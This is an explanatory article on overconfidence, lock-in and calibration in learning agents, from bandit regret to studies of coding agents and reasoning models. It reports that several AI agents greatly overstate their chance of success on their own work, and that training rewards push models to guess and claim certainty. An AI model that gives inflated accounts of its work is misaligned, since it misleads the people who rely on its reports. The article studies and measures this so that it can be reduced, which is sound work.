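# Overconfidence, premature convergence and belief drift in learning agents: causes and remedies

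## What it means for a learner to settle on a wrong belief

A learning agent is anything that acts, observes some of the results, and uses those observations to act better later. Examples include a doctor working out which treatment suits which patients, a recommendation system, and a robot learning to cross rough ground. A more recent example is the language model agent, a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reading the results. All of these agents act on beliefs that may be wrong. Further experience usually corrects the error, but the error can last indefinitely if the agent becomes confident too early and stops collecting the evidence that would correct it, or if it collects the evidence and handles it badly. Statisticians, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied parts of this problem, often under different names.

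### Belief as a probability

A belief here means the probability an agent gives to a claim. We can measure it by asking the agent or by watching what it does. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, made the second method exact. An experimenter offers someone a choice between two gambles for the same prize. One pays if the claim is true, and the other pays if a random draw from an urn produces a white ball. The experimenter then changes the mix of balls until the person has no preference between the gambles. If the urn then holds 30 white balls and 70 black ones, the person's probability for the claim is 0.3.

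Asking a learner what it believes and watching how it acts can give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who hates the anxiety of betting and so turns down cheap bets on things she firmly believes. Someone auditing a machine has a similar difficulty, since a cautious action may reflect either doubt or the serious consequences of failure.

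Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a belief should move when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds (a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1). In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* sets out, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the alternative is true:

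$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

A very low starting belief does little lasting harm if strong evidence keeps arriving. For example, an agent might start by giving a hypothesis odds of one to a million, then see ten observations that are each ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The first six bring the odds to even, and all ten bring them to $10^{10} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{4}$, or 10,000 to 1 in favour. This assumes that each observation is fresh evidence, because ten copies of one observation justify only one multiplication. With weaker evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of only 1.1 per observation, the same agent needs about 145 observations to reach even odds.

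A hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there, because zero times any ratio is zero. For this reason, Cromwell's rule, as stated in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, is never to give probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. On a logarithmic scale in powers of ten, the hypothesis above starts at one in a million, or −6, and each observation adds 1. Zero is at minus infinity on this scale, and Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that only infinitely strong evidence could move a belief between an infinite value and a finite one.

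Philosophers dispute whether the rule can hold without exception. Suppose an agent spreads its belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin. The claim that the coin is exactly fair then gets probability zero, which is not obviously incoherent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some defenders of the rule would give the claim an infinitely small probability instead. Others require only that the agent rank "exactly fair" above a contradiction. The dispute matters less to someone building a learner, because the agent still gives positive probability to every interval around one half, so tosses can bring it as close to the truth as anyone needs. The harm comes when an agent gives probability zero to a whole region that contains the truth.

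### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence higher than the record of outcomes justifies. Psychologists have used the word for three different errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes using the example of a ten-question quiz. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five answers right but got three. *Overplacement* is thinking you rank higher than you do, as when a student believes she came top but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is treating too narrow a range of values as possible, as when a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five but twenty of them scored above five.

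The distinction between overestimating one's score and overestimating one's rank matters because the two errors tend to occur on different tasks. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 short trivia quizzes of varying difficulty and paid them for accurate predictions of their scores. On the hard quizzes, students averaged 0.71 correct answers but believed they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64. When judging rank, however, people tend to think they are worse than others at hard tasks and better than others at easy ones.

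Moore and Healy's explanation does not assume that people are vain. Someone who expected to score five and leaves the test with a vague sense of having scored one will sensibly guess something in between. They know even less about other people's scores, so their guesses about others stay closer to five. Someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would show the same pattern. An agent that overestimates itself on a hard test may therefore be updating correctly from poor information, and we can't tell from the test alone whether it has a real fault.

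Overprecision is more persistent. When researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing, say, the length of the Nile, the range contains the answer less than half the time, according to Moore and Healy. Soll, Palley and colleagues put the lowest rate at about 50% in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. Changing how the question is asked changes the amount of overprecision but doesn't turn it into underprecision. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to predict when overprecision will occur.

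They also point out that most studies of overestimation ask for the probability that one particular answer is right. This can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of a single answer is both. Asking a language model how sure it is of an answer has the same problem. Asking it for a probability distribution over its total score on a set of questions separates the two.

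### What a test is worth

For a learner, overprecision does damage in a way that a simple calculation shows. An agent has 200 choices left to make. It knows one option well. There is another it has never tried, and it believes there is a 10% chance that this option is better by 0.2 per choice (otherwise the option is no better). One test, at a cost of 1, would settle the matter. The test is worth

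$$0.10 \times 0.2 \times 200 = 4$$

so the agent should pay for it, and expects to come out ahead by 3. A second agent is in the same position but puts the chance at 1%. By its reckoning the test is worth 0.4, so it skips the test. The break-even belief is 2.5%.

If the untried option really is better, the second agent forgoes 40 to save 1. Its later experience doesn't correct its belief, because it observes only the option it already knows. The probability it assigns to the untried option being better therefore stays at 1%. It won't decide to test later either, because the test becomes less valuable as fewer choices remain. An agent that declines to test with 200 choices left also declines with 150 or 50.

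It doesn't take much overprecision to turn a 10% chance into 1%. Suppose the known option pays 0.5 and both agents' best guess for the untried one is 0.4, with a bell-shaped spread of belief around that guess. If one agent's spread (the standard deviation) is 0.23, it sees about a 10% chance that the untried option pays at least 0.7. If the other's is 0.13, it sees about a 1% chance. People whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time are using ranges about 40% as wide as they should be, if their errors are bell-shaped. Narrowing a spread to 40% of its proper width would lower a warranted 10% to below 0.1%. The comparison is rough, since trivia questions aren't untried options, but it suggests that ordinary human overprecision would be more than enough to prevent a worthwhile test.

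*Premature convergence* is settling on a belief or a way of acting when further learning would still improve it by enough to outweigh the loss from learning. With 40 choices left, even the first agent should skip the test, which would then gain it 0.8 and lose it 1, so stopping at that point is not premature.

*Lock-in* is a state in which an agent's own behaviour keeps it from seeing the evidence that would correct it. The second agent is locked in if its 1% figure is wrong. It would behave the same way and see the same data if the figure were right, so its own record can't distinguish the two cases. Someone has to run the test or check how often comparable untried options turned out to be better.

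### Exploration, bandits and regret

*Exploration* is trying an option to learn about it, and *exploitation* is choosing the option that currently looks best. The simplest setting in which they conflict is the *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after slot machines and studied since the 1930s. An agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and exploring options that might give higher rewards later.

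The problem is hard because the learner gets feedback only on the option it chooses. In the running example of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023), a doctor sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but never sees how the same patient would have responded to another. In a bandit problem, unlike in ordinary statistical learning, the learner's choices produce the dataset, so a poor belief about an option can keep that option out of the data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise notes that an agent has no direct way to assess the quality of an action it doesn't play.

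*Regret* measures what this costs. It is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$, then over $T$ rounds

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t} \right).$$

If the untried option is better, an agent that tests it loses 1 on the test and nothing afterward. An agent that skips the test loses 0.2 in every round, which adds up to 40 over 200 rounds and 400 over 2,000. Theorists therefore ask whether regret per round shrinks toward zero over time. If it does, the agent's average reward approaches that of the best option. A locked-in agent's regret per round stays at 0.2. A designer can measure regret by running the agent in a simulation with known rewards. The agent can't compute its own regret, because it would need to know $\mu^{*}$, and a locked-in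 agent that treats its beliefs as correct will estimate its regret as zero.

### Where the errors enter

A learner can keep a wrong belief because its assumptions are fixed, it has not collected the data it needs, it updates its beliefs incorrectly, or its training signal is bad. Identifying the cause matters because a fix for one often does nothing for the others.

In practice, the zero-probability problem usually comes from fixed assumptions. Designers rarely assign a zero explicitly, but they choose which hypotheses the agent considers, and any they leave out get zero probability by default. If the truth is among those left out, the agent has a *misspecified model*, and updating by Bayes' rule can't correct it. The rule removes the possibilities that the evidence contradicts and scales up the rest until they sum to one, so the remaining hypotheses share all of the probability however badly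 they fit. The agent can become nearly certain of whichever wrong hypothesis fits the evidence best.

An agent that skips a test misses data that could correct a wrong belief. It may handle all the data it does see flawlessly and still be stuck with that belief. A *greedy agent*, which always exploits and never explores on purpose, runs this risk by design.

With faulty updating, the agent receives evidence but changes its belief by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. *Belief revision* is change that new evidence justifies (Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* uses the phrase for an ordinary update by likelihood ratio). *Belief drift* is change that new evidence doesn't justify. A single change is often hard to classify. Over many changes, it helps that an agent following Bayes' rule can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction on average, because if it expected to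 end up higher, it should already be higher. Suppose an agent believes a claim with probability 0.70 and is about to see the result of a check that comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result, which it expects with probability 0.62, would raise its belief to about 0.90, and a negative result would lower it to about 0.37. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.70.

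In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned this property into a measurement. They had language models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers, and a second model scored each one's belief at the start and at the end. Then they fitted a line predicting the change in belief from the starting belief. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, whatever the evidence. They call this *belief entrenchment* and found it widespread across models and prompts. On questions with known answers, more entrenchment went with less accurate forecasts.

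The slope can be misleading on its own. The averaging property holds relative to the agent's own expectations about the evidence, so a model that starts out underconfident, giving 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time, will predictably and correctly raise those probabilities when it sees good evidence. Drift can also leave the slope at zero, for instance when beliefs wander at random. Entrenchment is the more plausible reading of these results because the slope is linked with lower accuracy.

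The training signal, meaning the score or reward that shaped the agent, can directly teach overconfidence. Suppose a designer penalizes a forecaster by the distance between its stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A forecaster that believes a claim with probability 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1, so training on this score pushes it toward claiming certainty. Squaring the distance reverses the incentive, because the expected penalty for reporting 0.7 falls to 0.21 while the expected penalty for reporting 1 stays at 0.30. More data wouldn't fix the forecaster trained on the unsquared score, because its best report is still 1 whenever its belief is above one half.

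## Checking an agent's confidence against outcomes and training it to match

Checking whether an agent is overconfident requires recording the probability of success it gives for each task and whether the task succeeded, then comparing the two. The squared penalty, which removes a forecaster's reason to claim certainty, is useful both for this comparison and for training the agent to do better on it.

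### Collecting forecasts and outcomes

The tasks should be ones that somebody can mark as a success or failure without asking the agent, such as a software fix that either passes a set of tests or doesn't. The auditor asks the agent for its probability of success before it starts, at fixed points while it works, and after it finishes but before it learns the result. The first forecast helps people decide whether to assign the task, the ones made during the work help them decide whether to stop it, and the last helps them decide whether to accept the result. The auditor should score each point separately, because an agent can be well calibrated before a task and badly calibrated after it. Tasks the agent gave up on should stay in the record as failures.

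An auditor can read a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, or behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly on another. For an agent, the stated confidence is usually the one that matters, because users and other software see only the text, but it is sensitive to how the auditor phrases the question.

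A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be judging. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question with a candidate answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Attributing the answer to the user improved calibration without retraining. An auditor should therefore settle the wording and format before collecting forecasts and keep them the same throughout.

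### Calibration error, Brier score and discrimination

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success. To compute it, sort the forecasts into groups of similar confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). In each group, take the difference between the average forecast and the share of tasks that succeeded. Then average these differences, weighting each group by its size. With $N$ forecasts in total and $n_m$ of them in group $m$,

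$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\bigr|.$$

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. If $q_i$ is the forecast for task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25.

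*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 1 if every success had a higher forecast than every failure, and 0.5 if the forecasts carry no information about which tasks will succeed.

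Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and 22 succeed. If it gave every task 77%, its Brier score is

$$0.22 \times (1-0.77)^2 + 0.78 \times 0.77^2 \approx 0.47.$$

If the agent gave every task a 22% chance of success, its score would be about 0.17. The table also includes an agent that gives 20 of the tasks an 80% chance, and 16 of those succeed. It gives the other 80 tasks a 7.5% chance, and 6 of those succeed. In the last column, a success adds 1, a failure subtracts 1, and the agent takes on only the tasks to which it gives more than a 50% chance.

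| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% for every task | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 | −56 |
| 22% for every task | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% for 20 tasks, 7.5% for 80 tasks | 0 | 0.09 | 0.84 | +12 |

A low ECE is weak evidence that an agent knows which tasks it can do. The constant 22% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for every task. With this forecast, the agent avoids losing 56 only because it attempts nothing.

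AUROC has a different weakness, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the agent in the bottom row gave 95% and 70% instead of 80% and 7.5%, its AUROC would still be 0.84, but its ECE would be 0.53 and it would take on all 100 tasks. Anyone who has the record can easily correct this by reading 95% as 80% and 70% as 7.5%. Relabelling can't make a constant forecast distinguish between tasks. When an agent does badly, it is worth checking first whether it tends to give higher forecasts to the tasks it completes.

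Small samples also produce calibration error by chance. If 100 forecasts from a perfectly calibrated agent fall evenly into ten groups, the measured ECE will be about 0.10 on average, because ten tasks per group are too few to estimate a success rate accurately. ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. The Brier score needs no grouping, and it has a natural benchmark, since a constant forecast equal to the success rate $p$ scores $p(1-p)$. If an agent scores higher than this, its forecasts are less accurate than always forecasting its average success rate.

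### What coding agents predicted about their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, took these measurements on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each working as a coding agent. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. After each model attempted the tasks, a second agent running the same model estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded. The assessor was therefore as capable as the solver, and only the information available to it varied.

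Before the attempt, the assessor could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the attempt, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the solver's steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one version of this review, it was instructed to search for bugs before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
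| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overestimate before the task (points) | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overestimate after, ordinary review | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overestimate after, searching for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, searching for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast at the solved rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

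All three models' estimates were far too high. When Gemini reviewed finished patches, it predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, which is the 55-point gap that Kaddour and colleagues emphasize. Its forecasts before starting were even higher, averaging 99%.

Gemini's Brier score on finished patches was 0.65, well above the 0.47 that a constant forecast of 77% would get. This is because most of its forecasts were close to 100%, and the lower ones had almost no relation to which patches failed. An agent that gave 100% to a random 77% of the tasks and 0% to the rest would also score 0.65. Gemini's forecasts were too high on average and too extreme individually.

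Even with the bug search, every model's forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast equal to that model's success rate. The constant forecast has the advantage of using the actual rate, but a modest record of past outcomes would be enough to estimate it well.

Searching for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods tried. Kaddour and colleagues attribute this to ordinary reviewers noting what looks right about a patch and rarely trying to break it. One patch that failed had added a missing field to a list in a library catalogue's code. The ordinary reviewer thought this looked reasonable and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer searching for bugs gave it 25%, having found that another function would still leave the field out of the results.

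For GPT, however, the bug search seems to have lowered the reviewer's forecasts without making it better at telling working patches from failing ones. Forecasts fell by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that didn't. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to convert GPT's ordinary forecasts into observed success rates, brought its ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the rescaled forecasts had an AUROC of 0.58, so they were probably all close to the base rate, which would make them well calibrated but of little use for predicting which patches work.

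The bug search looks more useful for the other two models. Forecasts fell by 18 points on Gemini's failures and 5 on its successes, and by 16 and 8 on Claude's. These differences could be chance, since the two models had only 22 and 27 successes. The bug search also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. I expect most developers would do better to try rescaling first, since it needs only past outcomes, and then pay for the bug search if it improves AUROC on their own tasks.

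Favouritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the results. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident whether they were rating their own patches or each other's. Agreement among the three models wasn't a reliable sign that a forecast was right, either.

These models date from late 2025. Developers have since released stronger ones, but it is hard to tell from their reports whether the gap has closed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

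### Confidence partway through a task

Catching a failing attempt early would save time and money. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, forecasts of success fell as the work went on. Claude's average went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. But it fell by similar amounts on failed and successful attempts (slightly more on the successes), so the drop was little help in deciding which attempts to stop.

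Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in confidence. On a different set of coding tasks, they asked the agent doing the work to forecast its success after every action, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. The set-up may explain the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent to judge a partial record. The final forecast was significantly better than the first at separating successes from failures for only four of the ten models that Barkan and colleagues tested.

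Final forecasts were much more informative in research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions by searching the web and asked for a confidence score at every step. At the last step, AUROC averaged 0.85. Halfway through, no confidence measure averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none had reached 0.70.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to agents abandoning one line of search for another. On one question set, 87% of runs included such a switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. A low forecast before a switch reflects doubt about an approach that the agent is about to drop, so it doesn't predict the final result. They advise letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. In their experiments, this worked better than intervening partway.

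Final confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 on research questions, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished code. This may be because an agent can recognize an answer that fits every clue once it has found it, whereas a patch can look correct and still fail a test the agent hasn't seen. The confidence behind the 0.85 could still be too high, because AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

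### How training leaves models overconfident

Part of the explanation is how developers train and test language models. They often teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average, however small $p$ is.

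If the model also states a confidence $q$, the expected reward is still $p$, because the reward doesn't depend on $q$. A wrong guess gets the same reward whether the model gave it 99% or 20%. This reward doesn't itself raise stated confidence, but it doesn't lower high confidence either.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, then asked it for its confidence. It answered 63% correctly, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures we would see if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The untrained model was also badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.53. Training improved its accuracy but did not teach the model to recognize when it was wrong. On unfamiliar question sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

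Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about public benchmarks. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score when

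$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a guess with an even chance of being right loses 4 on average. This checks only which side of the threshold the model's confidence falls on, but it needs no stated probability, and developers could add it to the benchmarks they already use. The argument establishes what the incentive is. It doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from it.

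The early stage of training has a better incentive. Developers first train a model to predict text, using a score based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Kalai and colleagues show that this tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because training isn't finished if uniformly raising or lowering a set of probabilities would still improve the score. Later stages worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points, and putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7.

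Preference training, one of the later stages, uses people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers typically fit a *reward model* to predict those choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence ratings to answers. They found that reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when its confidence rating was 7 to 10 out of 10 than when it was 0 to 3, even if people had rejected the answer. Training on such a reward model directly rewards the language model for claiming to be sure.

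Leng and colleagues tested two ways to reduce overconfidence. The first retrains the reward model to score good answers higher when they are given with high confidence, and bad answers higher when they are given with low confidence. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training, so that high confidence earns a bonus only if the answer scored above the recent average. Both reduced calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. On one set of maths problems, retraining the reward model reduced a model's expected calibration error (ECE) by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. The second method assumes that answers the reward model scores highly are right. If people tend to prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, this method would teach the model to be confident in such answers.

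Preference training can also make a model worse at detecting its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own work flagged 67.8% of its mistakes before preference training and about 45% afterwards. One suggested reason is that the training narrows the range of answers the model produces and makes it more confident in those that remain.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

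A reward that includes the stated probability can correct this. Suppose a claim has probability $p$ and a forecaster reports $q$. The expected Brier penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the claim is true and $q^2$ if it is false, each weighted by its probability:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on the report, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting its true belief, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*.

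The Brier penalty alone would be a bad reward for a model that also chooses its answers. It could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and avoid any penalty. Damani and colleagues therefore add the ordinary reward for being right. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $y - (q-y)^2$, and its expected value works out as

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

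With honest confidence this equals $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it lacks this property. Its penalties have no upper limit, so combining it with the same reward can favor wrong answers. An answer with an even chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. The model could earn 0 instead by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

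In the experiment, the new reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for right-or-wrong training, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had learned to distinguish some of its correct answers from incorrect ones, not just to report its average success rate. On six unfamiliar question sets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

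The main drawback was that a typical response grew from 92 tokens (the word fragments a model produces) to 249, because the model reasoned about its uncertainty before giving a number. Skipping that reasoning cut the length to 113 tokens but raised ECE to 0.09. A separate classifier trained to predict whether answers were right did nearly as well on familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.07, but it required a second large model and did slightly worse on unfamiliar ones.

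Other work suggests that accuracy and calibration can conflict during training. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), as ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks improved a model's accuracy, its confidence became steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, the change that most improves accuracy partly opposes the change that most improves calibration. Making right answers more likely also makes confident answers more likely, which raises average confidence when it should be falling.

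This conflict is compatible with the result of Damani and colleagues because it is about the direction of each training step, while their proof covers only the best the model could do under the combined reward. In practice, accuracy and calibration can improve together if the training includes a calibration term.

Models still use only a few numbers when they state their confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after training with calibration rewards, forecasts clustered on a few values, and right and wrong answers shared those values. The paper proposes reading the confidence from the model as a continuous number, which training can adjust directly.

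*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended calibration rewards from single answers to agents working through long tasks. The agent, a small open-weight model, worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. During training, it attempted each task six times and stated at every step how confident it was that it would eventually succeed. The reward compared each forecast with the attempt's outcome. Four versions of the reward reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed near 20%.

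Much of that improvement came from the agent learning how often it fails. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts run longer. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always forecasting 5.7% would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better than that constant forecast.

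The agents learned something about which tasks they could do. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But AUROC can rise because an agent recognizes hard tasks or because it recognizes attempts that are going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no detectable gain. A second simulation, TextWorld, showed some gain in the first few steps, but it disappeared over the full episode.

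Such an agent can therefore use its confidence to turn down a task it is likely to fail, or to ask a person for help at the outset. But it can't reliably tell when its current approach has gone wrong and it should try another, which is what an agent committed to a bad approach most needs to know.

### New kinds of task and options never tried

An agent's calibration on past tasks may not carry over to new ones, most simply because the new tasks are easier or harder. An agent that has learned to report 22% confidence will be 38 points too low if it still reports 22% on tasks where it succeeds 60% of the time. More informative forecasts can also transfer poorly. In *CALIBER* (2026), training a model to state its confidence on maths problems improved its calibration on some unfamiliar question sets, though errors remained. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports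 that a method for reading confidence from a model's internal activity brought no consistent improvement when transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

A confidence threshold set on one kind of question can fail on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that answered only when its confidence passed a threshold chosen to limit errors. With a threshold set on one collection of multiple-choice questions, a model answered 29% of another collection, compared with 70% when the threshold was set on that second collection. A threshold transferred between two collections of trivia-style questions let through no answers. A developer who moves an agent to a new kind of work therefore needs a fresh sample of outcomes from that work.

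An agent sees outcomes only for the tasks it attempts. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, chosen so that the model could complete half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the models learned the result only if they accepted. Some became more selective after failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. The models' choices were reasonable given their forecasts of success, so poor forecasts limited their profits.

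Those models were too optimistic, but they accepted contracts and failed at some, which gave them evidence that could correct the error. An agent that is too pessimistic gets no such evidence about the tasks it declines. Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, accepts them all, and succeeds at 80. It estimates a 20% chance on each of another 100 and declines them all. It is perfectly calibrated on the tasks it attempted. If it could have completed 60 of the tasks it declined, its ECE over all 200 would be 0.20, but this error would not appear in its record.

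To find out, the agent or its developer has to try some of the declined tasks. Suppose each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1. If the 20% forecast is right, attempting 20 of the tasks at random should produce about 4 successes and lose about $12. If the true rate is 60%, the trial should produce about 12 successes and earn about $4, and accepting the remaining 80 tasks would earn about $16 more. Twelve successes would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance if the 20% forecast were right.

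## When a fixed false assumption spoils the rest of what is learned

An agent that tries some of the tasks it usually declines can find out that it has been too pessimistic, if it can revise the belief that was wrong. It may be unable to, either because a designer built the belief in as a fixed assumption or because the agent holds it with certainty, and evidence doesn't change a belief at probability one or zero. The agent then has to account for every surprise by changing its other beliefs. Those become wrong as a result, and more data can make them worse.

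### Settling on the closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 90% or that it is 10%. It starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 20 heads and 10 tails, the odds are $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The agent is now practically certain of a false hypothesis. It would turn down a ticket that costs 0.20 and pays 1 on tails, because it values the ticket at 0.10 when it is worth about 0.33.

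The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this is the general pattern for an agent that follows Bayes' rule with a misspecified model. Its belief concentrates on whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the truth, where the distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If $p^*(x)$ is the true probability of result $x$ and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability under hypothesis $\theta$, the divergence is

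$$D(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_x p^*(x)\,\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

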